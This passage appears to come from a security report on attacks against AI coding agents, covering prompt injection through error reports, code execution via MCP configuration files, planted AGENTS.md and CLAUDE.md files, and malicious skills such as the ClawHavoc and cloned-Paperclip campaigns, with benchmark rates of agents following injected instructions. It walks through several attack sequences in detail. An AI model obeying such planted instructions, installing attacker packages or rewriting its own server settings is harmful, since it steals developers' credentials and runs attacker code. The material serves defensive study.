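A filter can inspect each tool result before it reaches the model and remove or flag anything that resembles an injection. Sentry's filter for Tenet's string blocks only copies of the published test.

Broader filters use a trained classifier to recognise injections. StackOne's product page *Sentry MCP Server* advertises a scanner that checks every Sentry response with 88.7% accuracy. This is a vendor's claim, and accuracy alone doesn't separate missed attacks from false alarms. If the scanner were right 88.7% of the time on both hostile and harmless responses, and checked 10,000 responses of which 10 were hostile, it would miss about one attack and raise about 1,130 false alarms. Fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be genuine, and a developer who had to check them all would soon stop reading them.

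Error reports are hard for any such classifier to filter because legitimate ones also contain commands, file paths and advice. A real fix and Tenet's may differ only in the package name, so the filter would need information about whether that package is safe. Filters work better against instructions that don't belong in the data, such as a request for a private key in a calendar entry. They can reduce the number of attacks that reach the model, but a team cannot treat the text that gets through as safe.

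### Training models to resist

In the November 2025 tests of seven clients, Claude Sonnet 4.5 often refused poisoned tool definitions, which suggests that training models to ignore injected instructions has had some success. Tenet's 85% result from June 2026 suggests much less resistance to a false error report. The two results are hard to compare because the researchers used different agents, versions and settings. Still, the gap would make sense if models are more likely to follow an instruction that fits the task.

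The Next Web and Infosecurity Magazine both report that agents ran Tenet's command even when the prompt included an instruction to ignore untrusted data. That instruction works only if the model can identify the advice as coming from an outside source, and the attacker had formatted it to look like Sentry's.

Better training may bring the success rate far below 85%. Suppose that a model follows only 1% of the injected instructions it reads. This rate is an assumption for the sake of the arithmetic, not a measurement of any current model. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* hostile items succeeds is

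1 − (1 − 0.01)^*n*

If each hostile item independently has a 1% chance of success, an agent that reads 10 of them has a 9.6% chance of following at least one. That chance rises to 63% for 100 hostile items and 95% for 300. Harmless items don't affect it, so an agent that reads 10,000 issues, of which one in a thousand is hostile, also has a 9.6% chance. On a public tracker, however, the attacker decides how many hostile issues to file. Cutting the success rate to 0.1% would reduce the risk from 100 hostile items to 9.5%, but 1,000 items would bring it back to 63%.

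Real attempts are not independent. A model that has refused a particular wording will probably refuse it again, so 100 copies of one issue are less dangerous than 100 different ones. But an attacker can test many wordings on a private copy of the same product and send only the one that works, and the average success rate then understates the danger.

An attacker with many targets can succeed without trying any of them more than once. If an agent at each of the 2,388 organisations that Tenet identified read one fake event, a 1% success rate would compromise about 24 organisations on average. Each compromised agent would run the attacker's code with the full access of its developer's account, so the damage would depend on how narrow the credentials were and on whether the harness restricted what the agent could do after reading outside text.

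## Code execution through tool configuration and vulnerable servers

The attacks through Sentry, GitHub and Context7 required a model to follow hostile text. An attacker who controls the configuration of a local MCP server can skip that step, because the server's entry there specifies a command that the harness runs.

### How a server entry runs code

When a developer opens Claude Code in a trusted project, it requests a list of tools from each server in the project's .mcp.json file. A local server must be running to respond, so Claude Code first runs the command in that server's entry. Kev Breen's *Claude Code RCE Vulnerability* (Immersive Labs, 2026) reports that Claude Code doesn't check whether the command starts a real MCP server, so the command can start any program. The model isn't involved in running the command, so training it to refuse hostile instructions doesn't prevent this.

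A reviewer can't rely on the entry's name, since an attacker can choose one that suits the project. The command to run a malicious package may look ordinary too, because many legitimate entries also download and start a package from npm. The reviewer therefore has to check the package as well.

Attackers already use other project files in this way. Google Cloud describes a tasks.json, a file of commands for the editor VS Code, designed to download and run code when someone opened the project folder. An analyst at Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, confirmed that the file was malicious, and Google linked it to a known attacker.

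### Entries that arrive with a repository

Cursor used to ask for approval only when it first encountered a server entry. Check Point researchers Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025) reported in *CVE-2025-54136* that Cursor stored the approval under the entry's name and ignored later changes to the command. They called the flaw MCPoison. An attacker with write access to a shared repository could commit an entry with a harmless command, wait for a colleague to approve it, and then replace the command. Each time the colleague opened the project, Cursor ran the new command without asking. The method resembles a rug pull, except that the change is in the project's own files.

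Vulners' *CVE-2025-54136 Cursor's Modification of MCP Server Definitions Bypasses Manual Re-approvals* lists Cursor 1.2.4 and earlier as affected. Cursor released version 1.3 on 29 July 2025, and Charikov and colleagues confirmed that it fixed the flaw. In their tests, any change to an entry, even an added space, triggered a new approval prompt.

CVE-2025-59536, a flaw in Claude Code, let a malicious repository run a command without any approval once a developer had cloned it and started Claude Code in it. Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026), in *Caught in the Hook*, found that a repository could include a settings file that approved the servers in its own .mcp.json. Claude Code applied those settings before the user had answered the dialog that asked whether to trust the project. In the researchers' test, the command opened a calculator on top of that dialog. Anthropic fixed the flaw on 22 September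 2025, 19 days after the report, so that no server starts before the user has given approval. *git clone && Enjoy Your New Backdoor* (2026) gives the fixed version as 1.0.111.

Since that fix, Claude Code has relied heavily on workspace trust to protect against hostile repositories. Workspace trust is a one-time decision to let an agent load the configuration in a project folder. The security company Adversa AI tested four command-line agents, including Claude Code and Gemini CLI, and found that pressing Enter once at the trust prompt could start a server outside any sandbox.

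Breen's report, published on 6 August 2026, concerns changes made to a project after the user has trusted its folder. Suppose the maintainer of an open-source project has done so. Months later, a stranger submits a bug fix as a pull request, and its branch includes an .mcp.json altered to run the stranger's command. When the maintainer switches to the branch and opens Claude Code to review the fix, Claude Code runs the command without prompting again, even if the maintainer isn't logged in to an Anthropic account. Anthropic told Breen that this was "working as designed", so there is no fixed version to install.

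The security company Mindgard had raised the same problem with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in February. Its *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* describes nearly identical behaviour in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, which each check trust once and continue to rely on that check after the files have changed. Antunovic writes there that Anthropic and OpenAI closed the reports they received as informational and Google marked the one it received "Won't Fix".

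### What a trust decision should cover

Anthropic says that trusting a folder covers its configuration and anything the user later checks out into it, including other branches, so a malicious branch is "outside the threat model of the trust prompt". It adds that workspace trust in VS Code works the same way. A reasonable argument for this position is that a hostile branch can also run code through its build scripts or tests, so a stricter check on .mcp.json would not make the branch safe to work in.

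NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a compromised software library that changed what Codex did by writing a malicious AGENTS.md file. OpenAI similarly concluded that this attack added no significant risk, because a compromised library can already run code.

Breen accepts that Anthropic describes its trust model correctly, but he thinks the model is wrong. He argues that trusting a repository is different from trusting every branch proposed for it. His argument is strongest for code review. A careful maintainer can check whether a stranger's branch is safe by reading it without running its build or tests, but opening Claude Code to help with the reading runs the command.

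Breen proposes checking the hash of every configuration file that can run code, as Invariant Labs recommended for tool definitions. If a file had changed since the user granted trust, the harness would withdraw trust, show the user which file changed and ask again.

Anthropic's approach spares developers repeated prompts, but they have to inspect the agent configuration on every branch before opening the agent there. A developer who forgets once may expose every credential on the machine. Breen found that the tools don't work without trust, so refusing it isn't practical. Gal Weizman of Forever Security, a company that monitors coding agents, makes the same complaint in Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026), saying that "everyone just hits 'Trust'".

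Tying consent to the exact configuration means more prompts for users, as does hashing tool definitions. Breen concedes that some people will click through the prompts and that an attacker with access to the machine could alter the stored hashes. Cursor has asked for approval again after each change since version 1.3, which shows that a product can do this but not how carefully users read the prompts. A hash of the configuration entry also doesn't detect changes to the program that the entry starts, such as a new version of a package or an edited script elsewhere in the repository.

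Anthropic did treat loading a pull request's .mcp.json as a security flaw in claude-code-action, its tool for running Claude Code automatically on GitHub. According to OSV, the tool checked out the pull request's branch and enabled every MCP server listed in that file. An attacker could open a pull request with a malicious command in .mcp.json and wait for a privileged user or an automatic job to start Claude Code on it. The command would then run on the machine handling the job and could steal the keys and tokens available there. Tenable's *Anthropic Claude Code Action Runner Arbitrary Code Execution* rates the flaw, CVE-2026-47751, as medium. Rapid7 lists versions before 1.0.74 as affected.

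The different treatment makes some sense, because Claude Code shows no trust prompt when it runs unattended, so nobody had consented. But the fix could also be a compromise for developers' own machines. Version 1.0.74 takes .mcp.json and the Claude Code settings from the base branch, which is the branch the maintainers would merge the change into, and ignores the versions in the pull request. The same rule would have blocked Breen's attack without adding a prompt, although a contributor who wanted to test a new server would need a way to override it.

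### Entries that an injected agent writes

Cursor warned in its advisory on MCPoison that an attacker could edit the configuration file on the victim's own machine as well as in a repository, according to The Hacker News' *Cursor AI Code Editor Vulnerability* (2025). A coding agent can make that edit, since the configuration is a text file.

CurXecute (CVE-2025-54135), which Aim Security disclosed on 1 August 2025, worked this way in Cursor. Cursor asked for approval before the agent changed an existing MCP configuration file, but not before it created one. The attack therefore required a project without such a file and an agent that read the attacker's text, for instance in a message from a connected chat service. If the model followed the text, it created the file and Cursor ran the command in it. Cursor fixed the flaw in version 1.3.9. Tenable rates its severity at 8.5 out of 10 and MCPoison's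 at 7.2, and says that neither flaw was exploited before Cursor learned of it.

An injection can also persist by adding an entry to the tool configuration. After the model follows the injected instruction once, the harness can run the command at the start of later sessions without further action by the model.

Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* (22 October 2026), by Weizman and Omer Samet, describes a real attempt to do this. The company found a malicious AGENTS.md in the Downloads folder of a customer's computer. According to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026), the 13 KB file targeted Codex and looked like ordinary engineering guidelines. Forever's software stopped the agent from installing the malicious npm package that the file recommended.

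The researchers then reproduced the attack:

1. A test website saved the file to the Downloads folder without a click or a permission prompt.
2. The user opened Codex in that folder and gave it any task. Codex follows an AGENTS.md only in a trusted folder, and Downloads qualifies once the user has worked there.
3. Before starting the task, Codex added a server to its own settings and installed the package.
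4. The settings applied to the whole computer, so later sessions loaded the server too. Mynavi News' *CodexとClaude Codeに攻撃の恐れ、悪意ある指示ファイルで不正コード実行* (2026) specifies that this included sessions in other projects.

Codex ran the attacker's code, or a harmless substitute that opened a calculator, in more than 90% of attempts. Most attempts used the substitute. The rate applies only to agents opened in a folder that already contains the file. Forever says about half of its customers run a coding agent in Downloads, but its customers may differ from other companies. The website route has been shown to be possible, but nobody knows how the file reached the customer's computer.

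Claude Code resisted more often. The researchers wrote a separate CLAUDE.md with instructions to send model requests through a server they controlled, presented as a company gateway. Claude Code made the change about half the time. Each request carried the user's login token, which the researchers captured and used to take over the account. The server could also pose as the model and return commands for Claude Code to run. In about a fifth of tests, the researchers ran code within the same session.

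Donenfeld and Vanunu had used the same kind of redirection to steal a developer's API key before the developer answered the trust prompt. Anthropic fixed that flaw in December 2025 by delaying all requests until the developer had trusted the folder. The delay does not help when the agent changes the address in a folder the developer already trusts.

Weizman and Samet argue that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because an agent that obeys the instruction file in its folder is working as intended. This seems too generous to the vendors. A harness could refuse to change its server list unless the user confirms the exact command in a prompt that the model cannot answer. AGENTS.md could then still provide coding instructions, but it could not be used to install a persistent server without the user's approval.

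Until vendors add such a restriction, Forever advises users not to start agents in Downloads and to read any instruction file they didn't write before giving an agent access to it. It also advises them to check the agent's settings for unfamiliar servers and addresses. Deleting the planted file doesn't remove a server that the agent has already registered.

### Flaws in connectors and development kits

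A remote server normally runs no code on the developer's machine, but a flaw in the software that connects to it can let it do so. mcp-remote lets clients designed for local servers reach remote ones. In July 2025 the security company JFrog disclosed CVE-2025-6514, a flaw in how mcp-remote handled logins. mcp-remote took the address of the login page from the remote server and, without checking it properly, passed it to the operating system to open in a browser. A malicious server could supply an address that ran a command instead. The developer only had to connect to that server. On Windows the attacker could run any command, while on macOS and Linux they had less control over what ran. The flaw affected versions 0.0.5 to 0.1.15, and version 0.1.16 fixed it.

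In April 2026 OX Security made a much broader claim, that the official MCP development kits, which are code libraries for building MCP clients and servers, share a design flaw. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector* reports that OX began with GPT Researcher, an application that let users configure their own local MCP server. The machine hosting the application ran any command a user supplied, even if no MCP server started. OX traced this to the official kit, which launches the command it receives. The company says it ran commands on six live commercial services and that its work led to 10 CVEs rated high or critical.

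Anthropic and LangChain, which makes the adapter that GPT Researcher used, called this expected behaviour. Anthropic said it was not a valid vulnerability because changing the configuration file requires "explicit user permission". It later updated its security policy to urge caution with adapters for local servers and to make developers responsible for securing their own code.

Anthropic is right that this part of the kit is meant to launch programs, and that the serious mistake is in an application that lets a stranger choose the program. But Anthropic's argument about permission fits a coding agent that shows its user a proposed edit, not a hosted application, where the person supplying the command may be the attacker and the operator never sees a permission prompt.

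OX replies that tens of thousands of developers cannot each be expected to discover the danger, and the 10 CVEs suggest that many have missed it. A kit that accepted only approved commands by default would protect more applications but break some legitimate servers. No single version fixes the problem. OX says it helped patch numerous projects, while Anthropic left the launch behaviour in place. The claim that 200,000 servers are at risk calls for caution, because an application is open to this attack only if an outsider can influence the command.

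### Servers exposed to the internet

If a server exposes a shell tool on the internet without a login, an attacker can call it directly, without going through a coding agent. In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) ran four scans for such servers in July 2026. The scans drew on 11 sources, including package registries, MCP directories and internet-scanning services, and gathered up to 4,110 candidate addresses each. Padilla tried to open an MCP connection to each address, confirmed 640 different servers, and tested 414 of them for vulnerabilities.

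Of those 414 servers, 380 (91.8%) did not use OAuth, a standard way for users to log in and grant an application limited access. Across the confirmed servers, Padilla also counted 687 tool instances that could run shell commands without access controls. One server can offer several tools.

A server without OAuth may still require an API key or a fixed token. The 21 July scan is a better measure of open access. It found that 106 of 464 confirmed servers (23%) let anyone call their tools without a credential.

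Padilla's choice of servers also inflates the 91.8% figure. The scan excluded servers that answered the first connection with an authentication error, which removed many of the better-protected ones before testing. Sohail's smaller study kept such servers, and most of the servers it reached required a login. Neither sample represents all remote servers. Padilla's 640 servers are about 3% of the more than 21,000 endpoints that the scanning company Censys had detected by May.

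Padilla's automated tests flagged 47 servers for tool poisoning, whereas Kraishan found no obvious cases in source code. The two studies measured different things. Padilla's test planted a false tool definition in a request and checked whether it appeared in later responses, so a flagged server may be badly built without being malicious.

Of the 464 servers confirmed on 21 July, 193 were unreachable three days later. Padilla takes this as a sign that developers deploy servers without a security review. Many may also have been short-lived experiments that gave access to nothing valuable.

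The scan does show that exploitable servers exist. Padilla found 68 vulnerabilities serious enough to report, including one that let an attacker insert commands into database queries, and had published 19 of them at the time of writing. The scan cannot show how many coding agents connect to these servers. It also excluded local servers, so it does not estimate how many developers are exposed to a malicious .mcp.json. If a developer's agent connects to a vulnerable remote server, an attacker who takes control of that server can choose what the model reads in every result it returns.

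## Malicious skills: how they work and how common they are

An attacker publishes a malicious skill as a folder, a developer installs it, and the agent follows the instructions inside with the developer's permissions. The attack doesn't require a vulnerable server or a flaw in the harness.

### Why skills are hard to filter

An ordinary sentence in a skill can do harm, whereas a malicious npm package has to contain harmful code, which package scanners look for. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports 632 harmful features in 157 malicious skills, with 84.2% of the features in SKILL.md files and 8.5% in executable code.

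Defences against prompt injection don't suit skills either. Filters that search data for instructions have nothing to separate, because a skill consists of instructions. Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026) argue in *Skill-Inject* that more elaborate defences have the same problem. Marking outside text and training models to ignore commands in tool results both rely on the assumption that such text shouldn't contain commands. Another approach determines the permitted actions from the user's request before the agent reads anything from outside, but people install skills because they add steps that the request leaves out.

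The remaining option is to judge whether each instruction is harmful, which often depends on facts outside the file. For example, an instruction to copy every edited presentation to a backup server could be a sensible company practice or theft, depending on whether the company or an attacker runs the server. A model can't distinguish the two without information about which addresses the company approves.

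### Forms of attack

Most malicious skills researchers have found use a false setup step. The SKILL.md file describes an ordinary task but adds that the user or agent must first install a helper program, which is malware. *MalSkillBench* (2026) examined 703 malicious skills from ClawHub, the marketplace for the OpenClaw agent, and 607 of them (86.3%) worked this way. Even if the model refuses to install the helper, a user who believes the skill needs it may install it by hand.

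Harmful code can also be in a script bundled with the skill. Liu, Chen and colleagues describe a calculator skill with a script that gave the attacker a command line on the user's machine. The agent normally sees only the script's output, so a correct answer would have looked like proof that the skill worked.

Many skills include example code for the agent to adapt. Qu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Supply-Chain Poisoning Attacks Against LLM Coding Agent Skill Ecosystems*, hid harmful operations in such examples and in configuration templates. An agent that copies an example into its own work may then run the hidden operations, even though no sentence in the skill tells it to do anything suspicious. If the copied code adds the attacker's server to the machine's package sources, that setting remains after the skill is deleted.

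Finally, a skill can direct the agent to fetch instructions or code from a web address each time it runs. The skill's folder doesn't change after review, so its hash still matches, but whoever controls the address can replace the content at any time. Snyk (2026), a security vendor, found this pattern in 2.9% of the skills on ClawHub and in 21% of the malicious ones it had confirmed. By those figures, roughly 115 skills fetched content this way and Snyk had confirmed about 16 of them as malicious, so the pattern deserves a closer look but isn't proof of an attack.

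A skill can also affect later sessions. ramimac.me's *Agent Skill Supply Chain Risks* lists 19 attack routes, including skills that write rules into CLAUDE.md and skills that install hooks to send data out after each tool call. Other skills can run a command as soon as the harness loads them, before the model acts on anything in the file.

### How often agents follow malicious skills

In October 2025 Schmotz and colleagues took a skill that Anthropic had published for editing PowerPoint files and added a line telling the agent to run a backup script after each edit. The script uploaded the presentation to an outside server. When Claude Code asked for permission to run Python commands, the researchers chose the option not to be asked again. That approval also covered the backup script, so Claude Code uploaded the file without another prompt and reported that it had made a backup.

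Claude's web version blocked the upload because it allowed connections only to package managers. The researchers then got it to display a link containing a password from the last slide, which would have leaked the password if the user had opened it. They gave no success rate for either attack, and the first depended on the user approving a broad class of commands without reading the skill.

The *Skill-Inject* benchmark of February 2026 measured how often such attacks succeed in Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI. It used 202 pairs of a malicious instruction and a user task, spread over 23 skills. In 76 pairs, no agent should follow the instruction, such as one to encrypt the user's files and send the password to an attacker. In the other 126, the instruction, like the backup, could have been legitimate in some companies.

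Claude Haiku 4.5 followed the fewest of the plainly harmful instructions (8.5%), followed by Claude Opus 4.5 (15.9%), GPT-5.2 (18.3%), GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini 3 Pro (42.7% each), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (46.3%), Gemini 3 Flash (62.2%) and GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini (68.3%). Size didn't predict resistance, since Haiku is the smallest of the Claude models. Moving an instruction to another line of the same file often changed whether a model followed it. In a smaller set of instructions, each tried in five positions, Sonnet 4.5 followed 66.7% in at least one position.

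Sonnet 4.5 resisted the poisoned tool definitions in the November 2025 tests better than it resisted malicious skills. This may be because models give a skill more authority than a tool description, but the attacks also differed.

The instructions that depended on context succeeded in 41% to 79% of cases when the model had no company policy to consult. It seems harsh to count all of these as failures, because the model could not know whether the backup server was approved. In a fairer test, the system prompt identified the action as a policy violation. Success rates generally fell, but agents still followed 26.1% of the instructions on average across GPT-5.2-Codex, Opus 4.5 and a small GPT-5.1 model. The rate was 43.7% when the attacker had also written part of the skill's description.

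The researchers also tried a system prompt that approved the action, so that following the instruction was correct. Most models then followed it more often, but the Claude models didn't. Some of their resistance may therefore have come from a general tendency to reject such instructions, not from checking what the system prompt allowed. This tendency protects users from attackers but would also make some legitimate skills fail.

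Attacks succeeded more often when the harmful operation was in a script than when it was in text alone. For context-dependent instructions, the success rate was 71.8% with a script and 53.8% with text alone. For plainly harmful instructions, it was 62.8% with a script and 53.7% with text alone. In many cases the model hadn't read the script before running it.

### The same model in different harnesses

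In April 2026, Qu and colleagues published tests of poisoned examples that separate the model's contribution from the harness's better than the earlier work did. They wrote 81 malicious skills, used Claude Opus 4.6 to expand them to 1,070, and tried each skill with eight combinations of harness and model. Every trial used a routine request to process a file.

In the table, "wrote it" means the agent produced the harmful code without running it. The last column recalculates the share that ran the code, excluding runs that ended in a technical error.

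| Harness | Model | Refused | Wrote it | Ran it | Error | Ran it, errors excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85.9% | 11.1% | 2.3% | 0.7% | 2.4% |
| Claude Code | GLM-4.7 | 81.9% | 14.4% | 2.4% | 1.3% | 2.5% |
| Claude Code | MiniMax-M2.5 | 78.0% | 7.2% | 13.3% | 1.5% | 13.5% |
| OpenHands | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 65.4% | 11.2% | 10.7% | 12.6% | 12.3% |
| OpenHands | GLM-4.7 | 56.4% | 6.4% | 27.1% | 10.1% | 30.1% |
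| OpenHands | MiniMax-M2.5 | 8.5% | 1.5% | 25.5% | 64.5% | 71.8% |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 27.4% | 7.8% | 3.8% | 61.0% | 9.8% |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.4% | 9.8% | 4.2% | 6.5% | 4.5% |

GLM-4.7 ran the harmful code about 11 times as often in OpenHands, an open-source harness, as in Claude Code, and Sonnet 4.6 ran it more than four times as often. Qu and colleagues attribute the difference to Claude Code's built-in security checks, since OpenHands relied on the model alone. The harnesses may also have given the models different instructions and tools, so the experiment doesn't show how much those checks contributed. Whatever the cause, a team can't assume that a model that resisted attacks in one harness will resist them in another.

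The errors make two rows hard to interpret. Codex's 3.8% looks low mainly because 61% of its runs crashed or timed out. MiniMax-M2.5 in OpenHands ran the code in most of the runs that finished, but the 690 runs that failed to finish might have turned out differently.

Code that an agent writes but doesn't run can still do harm, because the developer may run it later or commit it to the project. Counting these cases, 11.6% to 33.5% of the attacks got past the defences, depending on the combination of agent and model. The attacks that succeeded against Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 tended to be short and to resemble routine configuration. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also judged the results, including its own, but two experts who checked a tenth of them agreed closely with its ratings.

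Qu and colleagues also tried direct commands in plain text against Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code, and none of the 1,070 attempts worked. Sonnet 4.6's predecessor had followed almost half of the plainly harmful instructions in Skill-Inject. The newer model may be more resistant, but the commands it faced were also cruder than those in Skill-Inject. After the researchers reported their findings, the makers of the harnesses confirmed four security problems and fixed two of them.

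### Where refusals came from

A low success rate doesn't always mean that the agent recognised the danger. *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, August 2026) examined this with Transurban, a toll-road company. The researchers took 471 shell commands from a public library of attack techniques and had six language models each write a harmless-sounding description for every command. The resulting 2,826 skills presented the command as a required check before work could begin.

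The attack succeeded in about 96% of runs on Gemini CLI, using Gemini 3 Flash, and in 72% to 74% on Qwen Code, using Qwen3-Coder-Plus. The agents explicitly refused on safety grounds in only 1.99% of the 5,629 completed runs. In most of the other failed attacks, the agent overlooked the command or mentioned it without running it. In 10.1% of the failed attacks on Qwen Code, the agent skipped the command because it was unrelated to the task, so a slightly more relevant command might have succeeded.

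The test was unusually favourable to the attacker. Both agents could run any command without approval, and the user's prompt directed them to look for available skills and carry out the necessary steps without asking. The researchers also counted an attack as successful if the agent only said it would run the command. They used three small models as judges. The judges agreed no better than chance on Qwen Code, but the final labels closely matched those of human reviewers.

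Yang and colleagues rightly note that a cleverer disguise could work better, so they call their attack success rates a lower bound. But fewer attacks would probably succeed against a developer who reads approval prompts. None of the four studies tested a current flagship model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

### ClawHavoc

The largest known campaign of malicious skills began in late January 2026 on ClawHub, the skill registry for OpenClaw. OpenClaw, formerly called Clawdbot and then Moltbot, is a self-hosted personal assistant that uses the same SKILL.md format as coding agents. According to Snyk, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish a skill on ClawHub without a security review.

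OpenSourceMalware found 28 malicious skills that attackers had published between 27 and 29 January for users of Claude Code and Moltbot. It found another 386 published between 31 January and 2 February. The skills posed as tools for automated cryptocurrency trading, installed password-stealing malware on macOS and Windows, and all used the same control server.

Koi then audited all 2,857 skills in the marketplace at the time, according to SC Media. Koi judged 341 malicious and linked 335 of them to one campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. The Hacker News (2026) reports that those 335 used false prerequisites to install Atomic Stealer, a commercial malware program for macOS. One had the unremarkable name youtube-summarize-pro. The version of Atomic Stealer that Trend Micro analysed copied files from the Desktop, Documents and Downloads folders and took passwords from Apple's keychain and from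 KeePass, a password manager.

*MalSkillBench* describes most real malicious skills as familiar software supply-chain abuse in a new format. Researchers have tested subtler attacks, such as poisoned examples, but attackers had little reason to use them while the old trick of listing a false prerequisite still worked.

Later totals for ClawHavoc are higher but hard to reconcile. VPN Central's *ClawHavoc Poisons OpenClaw ClawHub with 1,184 Malicious Skills* reports that researchers had traced 1,184 packages to 12 accounts by 5 February, including 677 to a single account. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a lower Cisco figure from March of more than 800 skills, or about 20% of the registry. The totals may differ because some counts include skills that ClawHub had already removed. Snyk's scan of 3,984 skills, also dated 5 February, found critical problems of any kind in only 534. If VPN Central's total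 is right, more than half of the campaign's skills had either disappeared by then or gone undetected in Snyk's scan.

All of these figures count skills that attackers published. They don't show how many people installed the malware.

### How many skills are malicious

Estimates of the share of skills that are dangerous range from 0.16% to more than a third, mainly because researchers counted different things. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skills in the Wild*, looked for risky patterns of any kind, while Liu, Chen and colleagues counted only skills they had seen misbehave. *MalSkills* (2026) covers the most skills, 150,108 from seven registries.

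| Who counted | Skills examined | What counted as a hit | Hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Wang and colleagues | 31,132 from two directories, December 2025 | Any of 14 risky patterns, deliberate or not | 26.1% |
| Liu, Chen and colleagues | 98,380 from the same directories, January 2026 | Malicious behaviour in a sandbox, confirmed by two reviewers | 157 (0.16%) |
| Koi, in The Hacker News | 2,857 on ClawHub, about 1 February 2026 | Malicious in Koi's judgement | 341 (11.9%) |
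| Snyk | 3,984, mostly from ClawHub, 5 February 2026 | Any security flaw | 1,467 (36.8%) |
| Snyk | The same 3,984 | A critical flaw | 534 (13.4%) |
| Snyk | The same 3,984 | Malicious content, confirmed by hand | 76 (1.9%) |
| VPN Central | ClawHub, to 5 February 2026 | Part of ClawHavoc | 1,184 |
| *MalSkills* | 150,108 from seven registries, published March 2026 | Flagged by a scanner and confirmed by hand | 400 (0.27%) |
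| Cisco, in *SKILLLITE* | ClawHub, March 2026 | Part of ClawHavoc | Over 800 (about 20%) |

The figure of 26.1% applies to the 31,132 skills that Liu, Wang and colleagues analysed. They had collected 42,447, but removed duplicates, very short skills and others they couldn't use. Their term "vulnerability" covers malicious code, careless code and practices that might help an attacker, such as failing to pin a dependency. Tools for security testing had the highest rate, 67.4%, partly because their normal functions look like attacks.

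Liu, Wang and colleagues also report that 5.2% of skills had high-severity patterns "strongly suggesting malicious intent". The inference about intent seems too strong, because they assigned severity automatically by type of pattern, without checking the skill authors' intent. A month later, the share of skills confirmed as malicious in a larger sample from the same two directories was about one-thirtieth of that figure.

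The 0.16% is a minimum. Liu, Chen and colleagues first scanned all 98,380 skills for suspicious patterns, which left 4,287. They ran each of these in an isolated container with fake credentials and watched for theft or hidden connections. Two researchers reviewed the 762 that set off an alarm and confirmed 157 as malicious. They then checked 413 of the unconfirmed suspicious skills and found that 1.9% were real attacks. If the rest were similar, the researchers missed about 80, which would raise the share to roughly 0.24%. Another 93.2% of that sample contained triggers that never fired during the 60-second test, so the test could not show whether those skills were malicious.

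Snyk's scan confirmed 76 malicious skills. The count is incomplete because the researchers didn't have time to review every skill their scanner had flagged, according to the *Technical Report* (2026) on the scan. The report also counts copies of the same malicious skill separately if they have different names or authors. Snyk's headline refers to "1467 Malicious Payloads", but its text gives 1,467 as the number of skills with any security flaw, including careless handling of passwords.

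Even among confirmed cases, ClawHub's share was far higher than that of the two directories. The directories list skills from public GitHub repositories, whereas ClawHub accepted uploads directly and was the target of a campaign when Koi counted. A few attackers can change such percentages within days. One attacker was responsible for 54.1% of Liu, Chen and colleagues' 157 skills, most of which imitated known brands from a template. The registries removed all 157 after the researchers reported them. Because these shares depend on a few people's uploads and the speed of moderation, a team can't use them as a stable estimate of risk.

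The share of flawed skills among those listed also differs from the share among those developers install. Snyk writes that anyone who installed a skill in the past month has a 13% chance of having one with a critical flaw. That holds only if people choose skills at random. Snyk's critical-level checks found no problems in the 100 most popular skills on another marketplace, skills.sh, though Snyk had adjusted its scanner to avoid false alarms on popular skills, which partly explains the result.

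### Cloned skills with 1.7 million installs

In July 2026 an attacker got malicious skills onto the list of trending skills on skills.sh, which the cloud company Vercel runs. The security company Zenity found the campaign and describes it in Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain*. It ran as follows:

1. On 2 July the attacker created a GitHub organisation with a name close to that of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, and copied Paperclip's entire repository, including its skills.
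2. By 5 July the copies had appeared on skills.sh. They were still identical to the genuine skills and began to collect installs.
3. On 11 July the attacker added a malicious setup guide in seven places. The skills directed the agent to open it only when Paperclip needed to be installed or started.
4. An agent that followed the guide downloaded a program from the attacker's server and ran it. The program searched more than 100 locations for SSH keys, cloud credentials, access tokens and other secrets, and sent them to the attacker.

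The campaign was a rug pull that combined a false setup step with code fetched from an outside address. A reviewer who read only the main SKILL.md files would have seen descriptions of legitimate work. Some skills sent the agent to another skill for the guide, so a reviewer who checked only one folder could also have missed the command.

By early August, skills.sh showed more than 1.7 million installs for the copied skills. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* calls these installs downloads in its headline. According to Zenity Labs, the total adds up the installs of every skill in the family and Vercel doesn't count unique users, so it isn't a count of people.

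The earlier figures suggest that the installs overlapped heavily. On 11 July the leading skill had 7,800 installs and six skills together had 46,600, so all six had nearly the same number, as would happen if most people installed the whole set at once. By August, several of the skills had close to 300,000 installs each. The 1.7 million installs may therefore represent about 280,000 installations of the set, some of which could be repeated installs or automated ones on temporary machines.

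Very few of these installs came before the attack, since the total on 11 July was less than 3% of the final total. But installing a skill wasn't enough for anything to be stolen. The agent also had to need Paperclip's setup guide, open it and run the command. Zenity doesn't know how many people were affected.

Vercel and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, removed the skills and repositories within 12 hours of Zenity's report, but copies remain on any machine where the user hasn't deleted them. TechRadar reports that Zenity also found dozens of other malicious or dangerous skills, and hundreds of empty names that someone appeared to be reserving for later attacks.

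The same attacker also published two malicious packages on PyPI, the main registry for Python software. Other researchers spotted the first in under two hours and the second within an hour. The skills stayed on skills.sh for 22 days after they became malicious.

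## Vetting extensions: scanning, pinning and allowlists

A team that doesn't want to rely on a registry to remove malware can vet extensions itself. For example, if a developer asks to use a public skill that prepares database migrations, the team can scan the skill's files and have someone read them before any agent loads it. The team can then pin the approved version and add it to an allowlist of the only extensions its agents may use.

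### What scanners inspect

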